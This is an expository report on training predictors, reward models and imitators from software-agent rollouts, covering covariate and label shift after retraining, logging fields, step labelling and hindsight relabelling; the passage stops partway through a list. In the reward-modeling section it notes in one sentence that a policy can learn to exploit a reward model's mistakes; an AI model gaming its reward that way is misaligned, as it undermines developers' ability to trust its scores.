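# Training sets built from agent rollouts, and how they fail when the agent changes

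## How a dataset depends on the agent that produced it

An agent is a program that repeatedly takes an action in an environment and receives the result. Examples include the controller of a robot arm and a language model that repairs software by typing commands. Developers record what their agents do and often use the recordings to train other models. They do this by supervised learning, which adjusts a model until its outputs match known right answers, called labels, on a set of example inputs. The trained model may copy an agent's good actions, score its work, or warn that a run is likely to fail.

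A dataset built from an agent's rollouts records only the situations that agent reached, such as being halfway through a repair, and the way it reached them. When developers retrain the agent, it reaches different situations, and it may do better or worse than before when continuing from the old ones. A model that was accurate on the old agent can be wrong about the new one for either reason.

### Policies, states and rollouts

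An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, now usually implemented by a neural network. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability distribution over the next action. Because the policy gives probabilities, the same agent can attempt the same task twice and do different things.

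A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded run of a task from start to end. For software agents, the record contains the agent's thoughts, actions and observations. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) gives the examples of a file edit with its confirmation and a shell command with its output. Large collections of these records now exist; *Continue or Restart?* (2026) uses 147,002 coding-agent runs, each labeled pass or fail by applying the agent's final patch and running the tests. The number of steps in a run is its horizon, T.

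The state is the information the policy uses to choose its next action. For a language-model agent, the state is text, which at its fullest includes the task description and everything that has happened in the run so far. The condition of the computer the agent works on is separate, so a corrupted file that no command has yet displayed is not part of the state. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents that play text games. Their state is the content of the agent's prompt, which includes the goal and the five most recent observations and actions, while the simulator's internal state is hidden from every model.

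A policy visits some states often and others hardly ever, and these frequencies are its state distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step t when policy π has chosen all the earlier actions, and average it over the run:

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

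One can estimate an agent's state distribution by pooling every step of many equally long rollouts and drawing from the pool at random. Training on rollouts usually samples steps the same way, so the model learns from a sample of the state distribution of the agent that produced the data.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company has a software-repair agent, version A. It runs A five times on each of 200 repair tasks, for 30 turns per attempt, which gives 1,000 rollouts and 30,000 recorded steps. A succeeds in 300 rollouts (30%) and fails in 700. The company trains a model on these records to predict, from a partial transcript, the probability that a rollout will succeed. Later it retrains the agent and releases it as version B, but keeps the old prediction model. Version A is the collecting policy, and version B is the later policy.

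### Five models that developers train on rollouts

The company could have built other kinds of model from the same 30,000 steps. Five kinds are common, and the word "predictor" refers to any of them.

| Predictor | Takes in | Puts out | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | a state | an action | what an expert did in that state |
| Reward model | an output or a rollout | a score | the judgement of people or of a checker |
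| Success predictor | a state | the probability that the run will succeed | how the run ended |
| Failure detector | a state, often only its recent steps | a failure score, and an alarm above some threshold | how the run ended |
| Environment model | a state and an action | the next observation | the observation that came next |

Ross and colleagues trained imitators for two video games. In a racing game, the input was the image on the screen and the label was a human player's steering. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the labels were the actions of a near-optimal planning program. Unlike the other entries in the table, the imitator is itself a policy, so it produces its own states once it starts to act.

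In the scheme of Leike and colleagues, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, for instance by preferring one trajectory to another, and a reward model learns to reproduce that feedback. The agent then trains on the model's rewards by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more frequent. The reward model therefore helps to create the policy it will score next, and that policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

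Reinforcement learning methods often include a success predictor too, called a "critic" or "value model". In the games that Gao and colleagues use, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward from a state is the probability of success from that state.

A failure detector estimates the probability that a run will fail and decides whether to stop it. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a detector from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each step, it takes in the text of the software issue, the eight most recent steps and the latest step that produced a patch, and gives a score. Enough high scores stop the run. They recorded 11 runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on each of 500 issues, which they split into 350 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. They then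 used the detector on three other models without retraining it. This setup is close to the invented case, with Qwen3.6-27B as version A and each of the other three models as version B.

Their detector needs only text that anyone can observe. Other designs use the agent's internals. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) mentions one that decides when to abort based on the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Retraining the agent changes the hidden states it computes from the same transcript, so such a detector receives new inputs even on familiar text.

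### The assumption that an agent's retraining breaks

Supervised learning aims for a low average error on all the inputs a model will ever meet. Nobody has all of those inputs, so training minimises the average error on a sample and relies on the sample to represent the rest. The default assumption, according to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The chapter gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs when the pictures stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Because the new pictures could not reveal the change, no method that learned from the old labels could classify them correctly.

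For the company's predictor, write $f(s)$ for its output in state s, y for the outcome of the run, and ℓ for the error measure. Training on A's rollouts makes the first of these averages small, and the company now needs the second to be small:

$$L_A(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A(y \mid s)}\big[\ell(f(s), y)\big]$$

$$L_B(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_B}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_B(y \mid s)}\big[\ell(f(s), y)\big]$$

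A kind of state that makes up 3 of the 30,000 steps carries a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average training loss, so the predictor can be badly wrong there and barely raise that loss. If B reaches that kind of state in half its runs, the same errors matter a great deal. Testing on held-out rollouts won't reveal the problem, because A produced those too.

Standard learning theory assumes that each input is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. An imitator breaks this assumption even if nobody retrains anything, because, as Ross and colleagues point out, its own actions influence its later inputs. In a racing game, for example, one wrong turn can put the car where the human player never drove. The imitator has no examples from there, so further errors can follow.

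### Covariate shift and label change

The two averages differ in the state distribution, $d_A$ against $d_B$, and in the distribution of the label in a given state, $p_A(y \mid s)$ against $p_B(y \mid s)$. Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the state distribution changes, so that inputs occur with new frequencies but the right label for each input stays the same. When the distribution of the label in a given state changes, the same input now has a different right label. This is label change (the textbook's term is concept shift).

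As long as the environment stays the same, changing the agent causes only covariate shift for an environment model. A test command in a given repository returns the same output whether A or B typed it. The model's overall accuracy can still fall, though, if the new agent more often takes steps that are hard to predict. Gao and colleagues trained an environment model on a household text game and tested it on held-out observations. Its predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of one policy's steps reveal new objects, compared with 30% of a more exploratory policy's steps. If both accuracies stay the same, the model is exactly right on about 92% of the first policy's steps and about 78% of the second's.

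Given the complete history and the next action, the result does not depend on which policy chose the earlier actions. But many models receive only a window of recent steps. For one of their two games, Gao and colleagues give the environment model the current observation and the last eight actions, without the observations that accompanied those actions. If B habitually installs a missing package at turn 3 and A never does, the window at turn 20 may look identical for both, even though the same command succeeds for B and fails for A. Truncating the history can therefore introduce label change that the model would not otherwise have.

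For a success predictor no length of history helps. Its target is the probability $V^\pi(s)$ that policy π succeeds from state s, and the relations that Gao and colleagues set out for it combine into one line:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_o p(o \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Here o is the next observation, and s′ is the state that results from adding the action and the observation to the history. The environment model has to learn $p(o \mid s,a)$, which does not involve the policy. The success predictor has to learn the left-hand side, which depends on the policy through both the choice of the next action and everything that happens afterwards.

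Suppose the company's agent has found the bug but not yet fixed it. From this state, A goes on to succeed 40% of the time and B 80%. Each run ends in success or failure, so a predictor trained perfectly on many of A's rollouts outputs their average, 0.4. That is correct for A but wrong for B, even when the transcript is identical. The predictor's average squared error in this state is 0.24 when A acts and 0.32 when B does. B's outcomes are actually easier to predict, because an output of 0.8 would reduce its error to 0.16. If the company stops every run whose estimated chance of success is below one half, it will stop B every time it reaches this state, even though 80% of those runs would have succeeded.

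More rollouts from A would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. The textbook chapter describes label change as much harder to correct in a principled way than covariate shift. In extreme cases, it suggests little except collecting new labels and training from scratch. When the change is gradual, it recommends updating the existing model with new data.

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how expensive it is to keep retraining a value model as the policy it evaluates improves. Its own value model takes a second input, a record of which earlier problems the policy solved and which it failed. The text of a rollout alone may not identify the policy, because two policies can write similar openings. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) sorts the failures of coding agents by cause. A run can fail because the issue is hard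 for most models, because this model is weak, or because this one attempt went badly. The text of the issue stays the same when the agent is retrained, but the model's weakness is what retraining is meant to change.

Whether an imitator or a reward model faces label change depends on what its labels mean. If one fixed expert supplies the right action for each state, that action stays right whichever learner reaches the state, so the imitator faces only covariate shift. The same is true of a reward model trained on judgements of finished work, provided the judges keep their standards. It is no longer true when labels depend on how some policy would continue. *SCAN* (2025) discusses a common way of labelling single reasoning steps, in which a "completer" model continues from the step several times and the label reflects how often it reaches the correct final answer. A predictor trained on these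 labels estimates the completer's chance of success, and a sound step can receive a poor label because the completer is weak.

Separating the two problems in practice requires some overlap in the states the agents reach. If B reaches states that A never reached, the data contain no outcome from A to compare with B's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this point formally: the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the two input distributions do not cover the same inputs. With agents, unlike in other fields, it is sometimes possible to obtain the missing outcome. If the company can restore the repository to how B left it, it can give A the transcript and let A finish the run.

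### Other things that can change

An agent's data can change for reasons other than a new policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into five components and defines a distributional shift as a change in at least one of them. For the repair agent, the initial states change when the company moves to another set of repositories, and the observation mechanism changes when a tool starts to cut off long outputs. The policy's implementation changes when engineers round the network's numbers to save memory, the transition dynamics change when a command starts to have a different effect, and the reward mechanism changes when someone rewrites the tests that decide success. The paper deliberately excludes ordinary retraining, classing the new states that a retrained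 policy visits, including any gap between an old dataset and a newly learned policy, as consequences of learning. Its definition therefore only partly overlaps with covariate shift, which includes the case where retraining alone leads B to new states. Rewritten tests do count as a shift under the paper's definition, and they can change the right label for a transcript that stays the same. The distinction is useful when several changes arrive at once. If the company releases B together with a new package installer, even the environment model's old labels can be wrong because of the installer, not the retraining.

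## Collecting and recording rollouts

To collect its 1,000 rollouts, with their 30,000 steps and 300 successes, the company had to choose which agent to run, on which tasks, how many times and for how long, and what to record. Developers can revise labels later, but they cannot recover details that nobody logged.

### Which policy to run

The simplest choice is to collect rollouts from the current agent. These rollouts sample the states that a predictor will encounter when it is first used, and their outcomes are right for that agent. However, they contain little of what the agent cannot yet do. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) notes that the abilities of existing agents can limit how varied and complex recorded rollouts are. Successes are also expensive to get from a weak agent. At A's success rate of 30%, the company pays for more than three runs per success on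 average.

Developers who want a model to imitate good actions often train it on runs from a stronger model, called the teacher. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher and stopped each attempt after 75 steps or $2 in cost. The teacher made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 repair tasks and succeeded in 36% of them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,016 of the successful runs solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked software issues.

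A teacher's runs, like the human player's driving in the racing game, contain no examples of recovering from the student's mistakes. Some methods supply these examples by having the teacher and student each take some of the turns in a run.

Another option is to run several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in its training. Their rollouts include the mistakes of early versions as well as the typical behavior of the latest one. They may also reach some states that version B will visit, but this isn't guaranteed because none of the checkpoints is version B.

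A mixture of policies covers the widest range of states, but it can make a success predictor inaccurate. Suppose a teacher succeeds 80% of the time from the state where the bug is found but unfixed, A succeeds 40% of the time from there, and the company pools equal numbers of visits by each. A predictor that isn't given the agent's identity will learn 60%, which is wrong for both. Recording which policy produced each rollout therefore makes a mixture much safer.

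### Skywork-SWE: one dataset from eight teachers

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-SWE*, collected successful runs from a mixture of models on a large scale. They began with metadata for 151,472 GitHub repositories and gathered 146,568 code changes that resolved a reported issue and modified test files. They then tried to install the repository for each change with one standard set of commands, which failed for 123,179 changes. For the rest, they ran the tests with and without the human-written fix and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 10,169 tasks from 2,531 repositories. They acknowledge that using the same installation commands for every repository loses a lot of usable data, and the losses presumably fall on projects with unusual dependencies.

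They gave the tasks to eight models, most of them proprietary, inside OpenHands, an agent framework that sends a model its prompts, executes its commands and returns the output. Each run could last up to 100 turns, and they kept it only if the final code passed all the tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 20.2% of its tasks. In total, 8,447 runs succeeded, and 8,209 of those also passed a check for consistent formatting. The success rates they list for each model imply about 70,000 attempts.

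OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 1,908 successful rollouts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest teacher, contributed 1,269. Although o3-mini solved only 15.9% of its tasks, it made roughly twice as many attempts as Gemini. The mix of training data therefore depends on how many attempts each model makes as well as on its ability.

Training on these runs raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6.4% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Zeng and colleagues also measured the success rate R after training on different numbers of trajectories N, and found a log-linear trend:

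$$R(N) \approx \alpha + \beta \log N$$

Each doubling of the data adds about the same number of percentage points, and the curve was still rising at 8,209 trajectories. But each doubling requires twice as many new trajectories as the one before, and at the same yield the next would take about 70,000 more attempts. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also reports gains from more data, up to 16,639 trajectories, but a filtered set with about 65% of the trajectories did almost as well. The number of trajectories is therefore only a rough guide to a dataset's value.

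These results concern imitators, which can learn from successful runs alone. The company's predictor also needs failed runs, so the roughly 60,000 runs that Zeng and colleagues left out of training would have been most of its data.

### Tasks, repeats and limits

Every run starts from a task. Real issues resemble the work an agent will do, but they take a lot of work to prepare, so Yang and colleagues put new bugs into working code. They had a language model alter or rewrite functions, applied mechanical edits, combined several bugs, and reversed old fixes. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. They then trained students on 507 successful teacher runs for each of four kinds of bug. The students solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after learning from reversed fixes, 8.8% from rewritten functions, 8.6% from mechanical edits, and 5.7% from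 functions that a model had deliberately broken. With margins of 1.5 to 1.8 points, only the last result is clearly different from the others.

With a budget of 1,000 runs, the company could have tried 1,000 tasks once instead of 200 tasks five times. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeats add, using five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on each of 300 issues. One attempt per issue solved 58.4 issues on average. A second attempt solved another 13.1, and the next three added 8.0, 5.1 and 3.4. Across all five attempts, the model solved 37 issues every time, 51 some of the time and 212 never. Its failed attempts at the same issue were also similar, editing mostly the same files.

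The 51 mixed issues are especially useful for training a success predictor. On each of the other 249, all five runs ended the same way, so a predictor could get them right by recognising the issue and ignoring what the agent did. Only repeated runs show which issues are mixed. But too many repeats can harm an imitator. Yang and colleagues found that tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse, so they kept at most three runs per task.

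Repeats are useful only if they differ, which depends partly on the sampling temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs tend to be near copies. In Zeng and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-V3 solved nearly as many tasks at temperature 1 (12.2%) as at 0 (12.9%). But temperature is part of the policy, so the company has already changed the agent if it records A at 1 and deploys it at 0.

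The cap on turns affects which states appear in the data and how runs are labeled. When Zeng and colleagues tested their trained model, it solved 28.2% of issues with a cap of 10 turns and 38.0% with a cap of 100, although the last 25 turns added only one point. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the agent was close to a fix. A's rollouts were capped at 30 turns, so if the company allows B 60, the data won't cover any of B's turns after the 30th. A run that is not close to a fix at turn 28 was almost certain to fail under the old cap, but may succeed under the new one.

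### Branching from a shared prefix

A rollout can start partway through a run. If the company saves a snapshot of the machine at turn 15, it can have A finish the run from there five times. This takes 15 + 5 × 15 = 90 turns, compared with 150 for five separate 30-turn runs. The five outcomes also give a direct estimate of A's chance of success from that state. But the five runs share their first half, so they contain fewer distinct states than separate runs would. States that follow the branching point also appear more often in the dataset than in A's normal behaviour.

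Li and colleagues use branching selectively. Their collector searches five earlier attempts at an issue for situations that deserve more effort, such as when an agent has edited a file and keeps reading code without running the tests. When a new run reaches such a situation, the agent proposes several next actions. The collector briefly tries two of them from the same snapshot, and the agent continues from the more promising one.

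Students trained on 1,500 of these runs solved 65.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of issues in nine programming languages, while students trained on 1,500 independent runs solved 63.3%. Branching without the earlier attempts raised the number of successful runs from 292 to 329, but the student scored only 63.4%, so more successes in the data did not explain the gain. Adding the earlier attempts raised the score by a further 2.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 4.6, so the true effect may be zero.

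When the collector chose between actions, 23% of runs succeeded, compared with 19% for the agent alone. A success predictor trained on the assisted runs would tend to overestimate how often the unassisted agent succeeds.

Li and colleagues also showed the agent written advice drawn from its earlier attempts. A student trained on these runs did worse than one trained on independent runs, by 1.3 points on the multilingual benchmark and 2.8 on another, possibly because it had learned to rely on advice that was missing at test time. Deleting the advice from the transcripts before training helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. The agent had seen the advice when it made its decisions, so a transcript without it omits part of the state.

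### What to log

A useful record lets someone rebuild each state and identify which policy acted in it. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) uses the term "trial record" for the evidence that researchers keep from a run so they can tell a scientific failure from an infrastructure failure and regrade the run without running the model again. The company will need the following fields.

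| Field | What to store | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | every message, command and output, as the model received it | labelling single steps; asking an expert what to do in a recorded state |
| Action probabilities | the log probability and ID of every token the agent produced | reweighting old data to resemble a later policy's |
| Policy version | the exact checkpoint and temperature; for a branch, also the parent run | testing a predictor on each version; keeping A's outcomes apart from B's |
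| Prompts and tool set-up | system prompt, tool definitions, framework version, machine image | converting transcripts; telling a changed agent from a changed environment |
| Random seed | the seeds for drawing tasks and for the environment | comparing A and B under the same conditions |
| Reason for ending | finished, reached the cap, ran out of budget or crashed | filtering out runs that failed for outside reasons |
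| Checker result | the result of each test, and the version of the tests | labelling whole runs, and relabelling them if the tests change |

The full history is easy to lose. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Relay, its logging software, the messages stored for each step can omit earlier conversation, tool definitions and system instructions. Rebuilding the model's original input therefore requires storing the complete requests. The framework version matters too. Zeng and colleagues found that different versions of OpenHands use different system prompts and can produce substantially different results with the same model.

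Action probabilities are the hardest field to add afterwards, because computing them again requires the old model and its exact input. *AgentTune* (2026) distinguishes "light" logs, which hold the content of a run, from "full" logs, which also hold log probabilities and mark which tokens the agent wrote. In its system, only the software that generates the model's tokens can produce full logs. The probability of an action follows from those of its tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$:

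$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_k \log \pi(w_k \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

If an action has three tokens with log probabilities of −0.1, −0.05 and −0.02, their sum is −0.17, so the agent had an 84% chance of choosing exactly that text. Token IDs belong in the rollout log because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

### Converting transcripts between frameworks

A transcript follows the conventions of the framework that produced it. Song and colleagues give the example of OpenHands, where agents act largely by running Python code, and SWE-agent, where they use structured shell commands and file operations. A student model trained on SWE-agent transcripts will write commands that OpenHands may not accept, and will expect output in a layout that OpenHands does not use. Before training, developers therefore translate each action and observation into the target framework's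 equivalent, substitute that framework's system prompt, and add the markers that the student uses to separate turns.

A discrepancy in the Skywork-SWE results suggests that a model may score lower when it is tested in a different framework from the one used for its training runs. Zeng and colleagues claim a 6.8-point lead over the SWE-smith student, but their results table lists that student at 40.2% and their own model at 38.0%. This is probably because the 40.2% comes from SWE-agent, the framework used for the student's training runs, while Zeng and colleagues made their own comparison in OpenHands. If so, the SWE-smith student scored about nine points lower in OpenHands than in SWE-agent.

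Writing a converter for every pair of dataset and framework soon becomes impractical. The Agent Data Protocol avoids this with a common intermediate format, in which a trajectory alternates between actions (a tool call, code or a message) and observations (text or a web page). Each dataset needs one converter into the format, and each framework needs one out of it. Song and colleagues wrote 4,892 lines of code to convert 13 datasets into the format, plus about 77 lines for each framework. For 100 frameworks, they estimate a total of 12,592 lines, compared with 489,200 if every pair had its own converter.

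The combined collection has about 1.3 million trajectories, but few are long agent runs. One dataset of synthetic tool-use instructions accounts for 1.05 million of them and averages 1.3 rounds. The six datasets that Song and colleagues class as recorded rollouts contain about 33,000 trajectories. SWE-smith adds 5,000, with an average of 26.8 rounds, close to the 30 turns of the company's agent.

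Newer formats aim to record runs in a shared form from the start. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* stores the agent's name and version, the model, and each step's messages, tool calls and observations, with optional fields for log probabilities and token IDs. Harbor's software can write ATIF files for OpenHands, Claude Code, Codex and several other agents, and the Go programming language project has a package that reads them. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a simpler format that reduces each step to a role and its text. People can annotate a run in this format, but it has no dedicated field for action probabilities.

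After conversion, the logged probabilities also no longer correspond to the transcript, because the collecting policy never read or wrote the re-rendered text. The company should therefore keep A's original logs alongside any converted copy. For its success predictor, it should convert transcripts to the format of the agent being observed. If B moves to a new framework, the predictor will receive text in a format it wasn't trained on, even where B behaves exactly as A did.

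## Labelling the recorded steps

Developers turn a recorded run into training data by pairing each input with a label. The possible labels differ in how much effort they take to produce and how often they are wrong, and some become wrong when agent B replaces agent A.

### Four training sets from one run

In one of A's 30-turn rollouts, $h_t$ is the history before turn t, $a_t$ is the action A then took, $o_t$ is the observation that came back, and y is the outcome of the run (1 for success, 0 for failure).

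| Model | Input | Label | Examples from this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | $h_t$ | $a_t$ | 30 |
| Environment model | $h_t$ and $a_t$ | $o_t$ | 30 |
| Success predictor | $h_t$ | y | 30 |
| Reward model | two runs of the same task | which run is better | none without a second run |

An imitator should copy only good actions, so developers usually train it on successful runs or ask an expert what to do in the states the agent reached. An environment model can learn from every run, because even a mistaken command shows how the environment responds.

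A reward model often learns from comparisons. If A solves a task in two of its five attempts, the company can pair each success with each failure and get six preferences. A task on which all five attempts ended the same way gives none, unless a person ranks them. For a preferred run τ⁺ and a rejected run τ⁻, the usual loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big)$$

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred run's score rises above the other's. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score learned this way is not a probability of success.

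### Copying the outcome to every step

The easiest label to obtain for a step is the outcome of its run. In the company's data, this gives 9,000 steps the label 1 and 21,000 the label 0. These labels suit the success predictor, which learns their average in each state. However, all 30 labels from a run repeat the same outcome, so the 30,000 labels contain at most 1,000 independent outcomes.

Copied outcomes are much less accurate as judgements of individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people label each of 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The steps came from 1,000 runs by five models on question-answering and tool-use tasks, and the annotators agreed on 89.1% of them. Depending on the benchmark, 26% to 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect. When these figures are weighted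 by the number of steps, copied outcomes would give about 30% of all steps the opposite of the right label. Most of these errors are correct steps in failed runs. Because 70% of A's runs failed, the same rates would mislabel about 10,000 of the company's 30,000 steps.

The 30% depends partly on a rule the annotators followed. After the agent made a mistake, they marked every later step that depended on the mistake as incorrect, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. Without this rule, more steps in failed runs would have counted as correct, and copied outcomes would have looked worse.

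A language model can judge the steps instead, but this may not help much. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators suggestions from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the suggestions matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. Copying each rollout's outcome to all its steps would match about 65%, counting every neutral step as an error. Newer models may do better.

Reinforcement learning from outcomes also gives every step of an attempt the same weight, whatever the step contributed. In the calculation that *InT* (2026) describes, that weight is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of all attempts at the task. If two of five attempts succeed, every step of a success gets +0.6 and every step of a failure gets −0.4. When runs have hundreds of steps, the noise from this uniform weighting can overwhelm the learning signal.

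Finding the step that ruined a run is difficult. *My FAULT* (2026) tests a method that uses self-diagnosis to concentrate the penalty for a failure on a few steps. A separate language model read 300 failed runs and marked in each the earliest step whose correction would most likely have saved the run. The method penalised that step most heavily in 82 runs (27%). Its rankings were still much better than random, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the marked step's position in the ranking) of 0.49 compared with 0.27. A single model marked the steps, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

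### Monte Carlo labels

Branching can also supply labels. The company has a policy (the completer) finish the run k times from a saved state, and uses the share of successes as the label:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i$$

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced these Monte Carlo labels for the steps of mathematical solutions.

The estimates are rough. If the true rate is 0.4 and k is 8, the standard error is

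$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{8}} \approx 0.17$$

so results of 2 out of 8 and 5 out of 8 are both unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

Labelling steps this way also takes a lot of compute. Labelling all 30,000 steps takes 240,000 continuations of about 15 turns each, or about 3.6 million turns, 120 times as many as the original rollouts. Labelling one randomly chosen state per rollout is more realistic, at 8,000 continuations and about 120,000 turns.

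A mathematical solution is only text, so a model can continue it from any line. For the repair agent, the company must also restore the files and running programs at every state it labels. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), earlier work on agents typically used this kind of labelling on fairly simple tasks with few turns, and it becomes infeasible on long, complex tasks.

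Developers who need only the first wrong step of a failed run don't have to test every step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, finds this step by binary search. It tests the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half must contain the mistake, and so on. A 30-turn run needs about five tests, so with k = 8 the search takes about 40 continuations instead of 240. The search relies on the run's prospects being good before the mistake and bad from then on, which isn't the case when an agent breaks something and later repairs it.

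The share of successes can serve as the label itself, which is then called a soft label. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. In *Math-Shepherd*, hard labels from four continuations by a 70-billion-parameter completer matched human judgement on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school maths solutions. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate. This is what one would expect, because a state with success rate q gets a positive hard label with probability

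$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

A hard label marks a state as good if at least one of k continuations from it succeeds. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success (q = 5%), the nearly hopeless state has a 19% chance of being marked good when k is 4 and a 34% chance when k is 8. Soft labels, which record the fraction of continuations that succeed, don't have this problem, because extra continuations tend to bring them closer to q.

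### Whose success the label measures

A Monte Carlo label is specific to the policy that finished the runs, so the company should store that policy's version with every label. It can also restart B from the states A recorded to get labels that are right for B. This would correct for label change, but the new labels would still cover only states that A reached.

Most research on these labels aims instead to train a process reward model, which scores each step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that a step's correctness is a property of the step itself, so an estimate that depends on a policy is bound to be noisy. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training models on three kinds of label and testing whether each model could find the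 first error in a solution. They report an F1 score, which is high only if a model both locates errors and recognises fully correct solutions.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (average F1) | Choosing the best of eight answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

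The Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of samples. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to completers that reach a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. The ranking of the three labelling methods reverses when the task is to choose among finished answers, though the differences there are small and a simple majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. Monte Carlo labels are therefore a poor guide to whether a step is correct, but this is not a reason to avoid them for the company's predictor, which has to estimate a policy's chance of success.

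*SCAN* compared labels from four completers with human annotations and found that labels were too low mainly on questions the completer seldom solved, where it failed even from correct steps. Labels were too high when the completer repaired an earlier mistake. *SCAN* compensates by dividing each label by the completer's success rate on the whole question, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose completer A succeeds 20% of the time from some state and 40% from the start of the task, while completer B succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. Both then give the state a label of 0.5. This adjustment helps when developers pool labels from several completers to judge steps, but it would be a mistake for a success predictor because it removes the difference between A and B that the predictor needs to learn.

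Findings differ on how to label steps from which only one or two continuations succeed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels on such steps act like wrong labels, because the few successes are often accidental. Yet Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got their best results by counting a step as correct if even one of eight continuations succeeded, and did worse with every stricter threshold. Both findings could hold if leaving these steps out works better than labelling them either way.

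Some methods label a step by the progress it makes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that adds a measure of how much the step improves a separate reference policy's chance of success. Progress is the difference between two estimates, one from before the step and one from after, so it is noisier than either. With eight continuations from each state, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24, so a step that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 is hard to distinguish from one that has no effect.

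*Math-Shepherd* also contains an early example of a reward model falling behind its policy. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels chose the best of 256 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the same kind of reward model supervised further training of that policy. Before the training, the reward model's choices beat a majority vote by 3.2 points on GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, and by 2.2 points on harder problems from MATH. Afterwards, they were only 1.0 point better on GSM8K and were 1.2 points worse on MATH. The paper attributes this to the original reward model being too weak for the improved policy. This remains a guess, because there was no freshly trained reward model for comparison. Majority voting also improves as the policy does, which would narrow the gap by itself.

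### Relabelling failures in hindsight

A's 700 failed runs seem useless to an imitator, but a run that fails at one task may have accomplished another. Hindsight relabelling keeps the actions and changes the goal. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent that reaches the wrong target can still learn how to reach that target. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, adapted it to language-model agents in four stages:

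1. A failure detector classifies the failed run and discards it if it contains nothing usable or has a major reasoning error.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent actually achieved, based on the recorded observations.
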